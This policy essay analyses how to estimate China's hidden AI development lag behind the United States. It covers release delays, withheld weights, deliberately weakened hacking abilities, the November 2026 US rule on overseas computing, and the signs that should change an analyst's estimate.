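The last row of the table shows that, for China to be secretly level with the United States, Chinese developers would have to hold back their models eight months longer than American developers do. If American developers waited two months, the model that a Chinese company released in October would have been ready the previous December.

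A change in the public lag may also have nothing to do with Chinese progress. Suppose the internal lag stays at eight months and Chinese developers always hold their models for one month. If American companies start holding theirs for five months instead of one, the public lag falls from eight months to

8 + (1 − 5) = 4 months

China would appear to have caught up by four months, even though neither country's developers had sped up or slowed down. This could distort comparisons over the next few years, because American companies have become more cautious with models that are good at hacking. It might already explain a little of the narrowing that UK AISI found.

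### How Chinese policy could make the public lag misleading

The CAC's review before launch can lengthen China's lag in chatbots, perhaps by months. But it probably has little effect on most published estimates, because those are for open-weight models and it isn't clear that developers need an accepted filing to upload weights. MOFCOM's proposed licensing might delay the release of weights too, though ministry officials say licensing would be almost immediate for open releases.

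Models would be harder to test if their weights were withheld. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and ran them on its own cloud servers. It could only query a closed model such as Alibaba's latest flagship, and the developer could block its account or serve it a different version. The Kimi K3 assessment had a milder version of this problem. The institutes tested K3 before its weights were public, and could run only a selection of their tests because of how the model was hosted.

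If testers respond by covering only open models, they will compare the American frontier with the second-best Chinese models. Suppose the best open Chinese model is eight months behind, but a closed model already on sale in China is only six months behind. The public lag is then six months, and an analyst who starts from eight will overstate it by two months, even before accounting for delays.

Several Chinese developers have cut their models' hacking ability, which could mislead testers in another way. CAISI ran its hacking tests on versions of the American models without system-level safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, so it measured something close to the best those models could do. But testers cannot restore hacking skills that a Chinese developer has removed during training. They would be comparing a nearly unrestricted American model with a deliberately weakened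 Chinese one.

This problem has probably barely affected the published hacking results so far. GLM-5.2 never refused to help in CAISI's ten exploit-development trials, and K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. But for models from autumn 2026 onwards, such as Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a poor hacking score will be much weaker evidence about what the developer can build.

Each correction to China's measured lag needs its own evidence and a corresponding American figure, because American companies also hold back models and restrict their most dangerous abilities. Otherwise, an analyst could start with a measured lag of eight months, subtract two for closed models, two for official review and two for weakened abilities, and wrongly conclude that China is secretly only two months behind.

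### Computing power and the pressure to release

A large hidden Chinese lead would need a lot of hidden computing power. As of October 2026, the largest known Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, according to Epoch. A secret project could combine the chips of several companies, but that would leave them fewer chips for their public models, and somebody would probably notice.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian argues that the extra electricity can help China run less efficient chips but can't make up for its lack of advanced chips and memory. Qian also doubts that China has an advantage in data, since Chinese and American developers train on much the same internet, and Chinese companies still buy specialised training data from abroad. This is a strong argument that China hasn't secretly moved far ahead, though it doesn't rule out an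 unreleased model a few months ahead of the public ones.

Developers also lose money and attention if they delay a release. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis in July but had fallen to ninth by mid-September. A company that held such a model for ten months would release one that no longer stood out. Bloomberg Intelligence describes a "brutal price war" among Chinese developers and thinks the industry could remain unprofitable until 2030, so few companies can afford to leave a finished product unsold.

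Moonshot's release dates make a delay of a month or two much more plausible than one of ten months. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. If it had held K3 back for ten months, it would have finished K3 in September 2025 and then released the weaker K2.5 four months later. It would be strange for a start-up to do that unless the government had ordered it.

These arguments are weaker for a model that its developer never meant to sell, because a state laboratory or a military contractor doesn't need customers. But it would need the same scarce chips as private companies, and it would have to compete with them for engineers.

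### The November 2026 rule on overseas computing

Many Chinese developers have got round the shortage of chips at home by renting computing power abroad. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to restrict this. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips destined for any data centre in the world that gives a company headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent is, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The rule can also cover chips already in a data centre if the operator starts using them to provide such access. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a job between two buildings.

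The threshold is roughly equivalent to 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Business Times. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, which is a plausible rate, 750 of them would perform 3 × 10^17. A training run as large as China's biggest would take

2 × 10^25 / (3 × 10^17) ≈ 6.7 × 10^7 seconds

or a little over two years. The limit therefore leaves room for small projects and for running existing models, but not for training a new flagship in a reasonable time.

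According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some operators that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and that the department will decide case by case.

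Reports of delays appeared within days. According to a Reuters report in The Business Times, based on unnamed sources, Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November, but the release could now slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.AI instead released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, which could delay Kimi K4 until about the middle of 2027. The Information separately reported that Moonshot had abandoned a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's newer chips in Indonesia.

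The rule can't explain why GLM-5.5 missed its November date. It was in force for less than two weeks of that month, and one source blamed part of the delay on American safeguards against distillation. The later slip to 2027 and Moonshot's longer interval are both forecasts. Stronger evidence of the rule's effect will come after February, when it should be clear which existing rental contracts have licences.

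Analysts expect the effect to differ between companies. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres than other developers, which combine Nvidia and Chinese chips. Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to use its chips. Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the safeguards against distillation to slow smaller updates first, and the limits on computing to mainly hurt the next generation of flagship models.

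The mood in China is gloomy but not desperate. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, told AFP the rule and the safeguards together amounted to a "total lockdown" in the short term. The founder of an education company said businesses that only build applications had hardly noticed them.

Analysts have to be careful about where they put these delays in the lag formula. The "Chinese delay" is the time between finishing a model and releasing it. Z.AI had apparently not finished training GLM-5.5, so its late release means that C, the date on which the developer first has the model, is later, not that the company or the state is holding a powerful unreleased model. The internal lag will therefore grow by as much as the public one, unless the United States slows down too.

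Z.AI and Moonshot could in theory be using the chip rule as an excuse while they hand finished models to the state. There is no evidence of this, and the pretence would be expensive. Z.AI is listed in Hong Kong, where CAISI put its market value at $65 billion in July, and investors usually penalise companies that miss deadlines. A simpler worry is that people close to the companies may be exaggerating the damage in these reports to persuade Washington to soften the rule, which is open for comment until 19 January.

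### What Beijing may know and what it can use

Even a perfect estimate of what Chinese developers have built would not show what the Chinese government can do with it. The government has known about Mythos since April but, as far as the public record shows, can't use it. Its agencies can use DeepSeek V4 Pro, since the weights are public. The state could probably demand the weights of the hypothetical Hangzhou company's secret hacking model, but it might not know that the model exists.

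In the earlier example, the Chinese company finished its model on 1 July and released it on 1 October. The MSS could use the model three months before the public if it got the weights as soon as the company finished, but it would have no head start if it learned about the model only from the launch announcement. An American estimate that gives only the developer's internal lag leaves out this difference.

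Using a model also takes chips and skilled staff, though the requirements are modest for some purposes. UK AISI estimated that a full attempt at its network simulation cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for two Anthropic models. An agency could therefore afford to run a weaker model many times.

This matters when a model succeeds only occasionally. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 22 attempts is

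1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 90%

At GLM-5.2's price, 22 attempts would cost about $1,000. Ten trials are too few to establish a success rate, and a real target would probably notice some of the failures. Still, a model that looks well behind on average could help a patient attacker with a list of poorly defended companies.

The November rule could slow the training of better models for years without taking away any open model that Chinese agencies have already downloaded. So if Chinese models fall further behind, American officials shouldn't treat that as evidence that Chinese hacking will become less dangerous.

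### Signs that should change an estimate

Outsiders can't observe an unreleased model directly, but they can look for its effects. The table lists signs that should change an analyst's estimate of how far behind China's unreleased models are.

| Sign | Effect on the estimated internal lag | Another possible explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model's training data end much longer before its release than its predecessors' did | Smaller, because the developer may have held it | The developer reused old data |
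| A model is far worse at hacking than its general scores suggest | Smaller for hacking, because the developer may have a stronger version | The developer never trained it to hack |
| A company uses enough chips for a very large training run, but no new model appears | Smaller | The run failed, or the company used the chips to serve customers |
| Hackers linked to the state suddenly exploit far more unknown flaws | Smaller for hacking | They are using an American or open model |
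| Developers publish their best weights soon after training ends | No hidden reduction, so the public lag is a good guide | They publish a weaker version and keep the best |
| Flagship releases slip while developers search for chips | Larger in future | Officials are delaying a finished model |
| American companies hold finished models for longer | Larger than the public lag suggests | The American models are late, not held back |
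| Huawei chips complete long training runs at a competitive speed | Smaller in future | The developer exaggerated how much it relied on them |

CAISI can already measure one of the signs in the table, because it calculates general and hacking capability separately. For GLM-5.2, the lag was about six months overall and four in hacking. If CAISI's next test found Kimi K3.1 Pro six months behind overall but twelve months behind in hacking, deliberate weakening would be a more likely explanation than a sudden loss of skill at Moonshot.

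US officials may soon have better information on computing as well. Under the November rule, exporters are expected to keep records of how overseas data centres check their customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control those customers. Operators that apply for licences will presumably have to describe how much computing they provide and to whom. US officials could compare those descriptions with the models that appear six months later. But the rule also gives Chinese developers a reason to move their largest training runs to Huawei chips in data centres in China, where they need no American licence and don't have to report anything to the US government.
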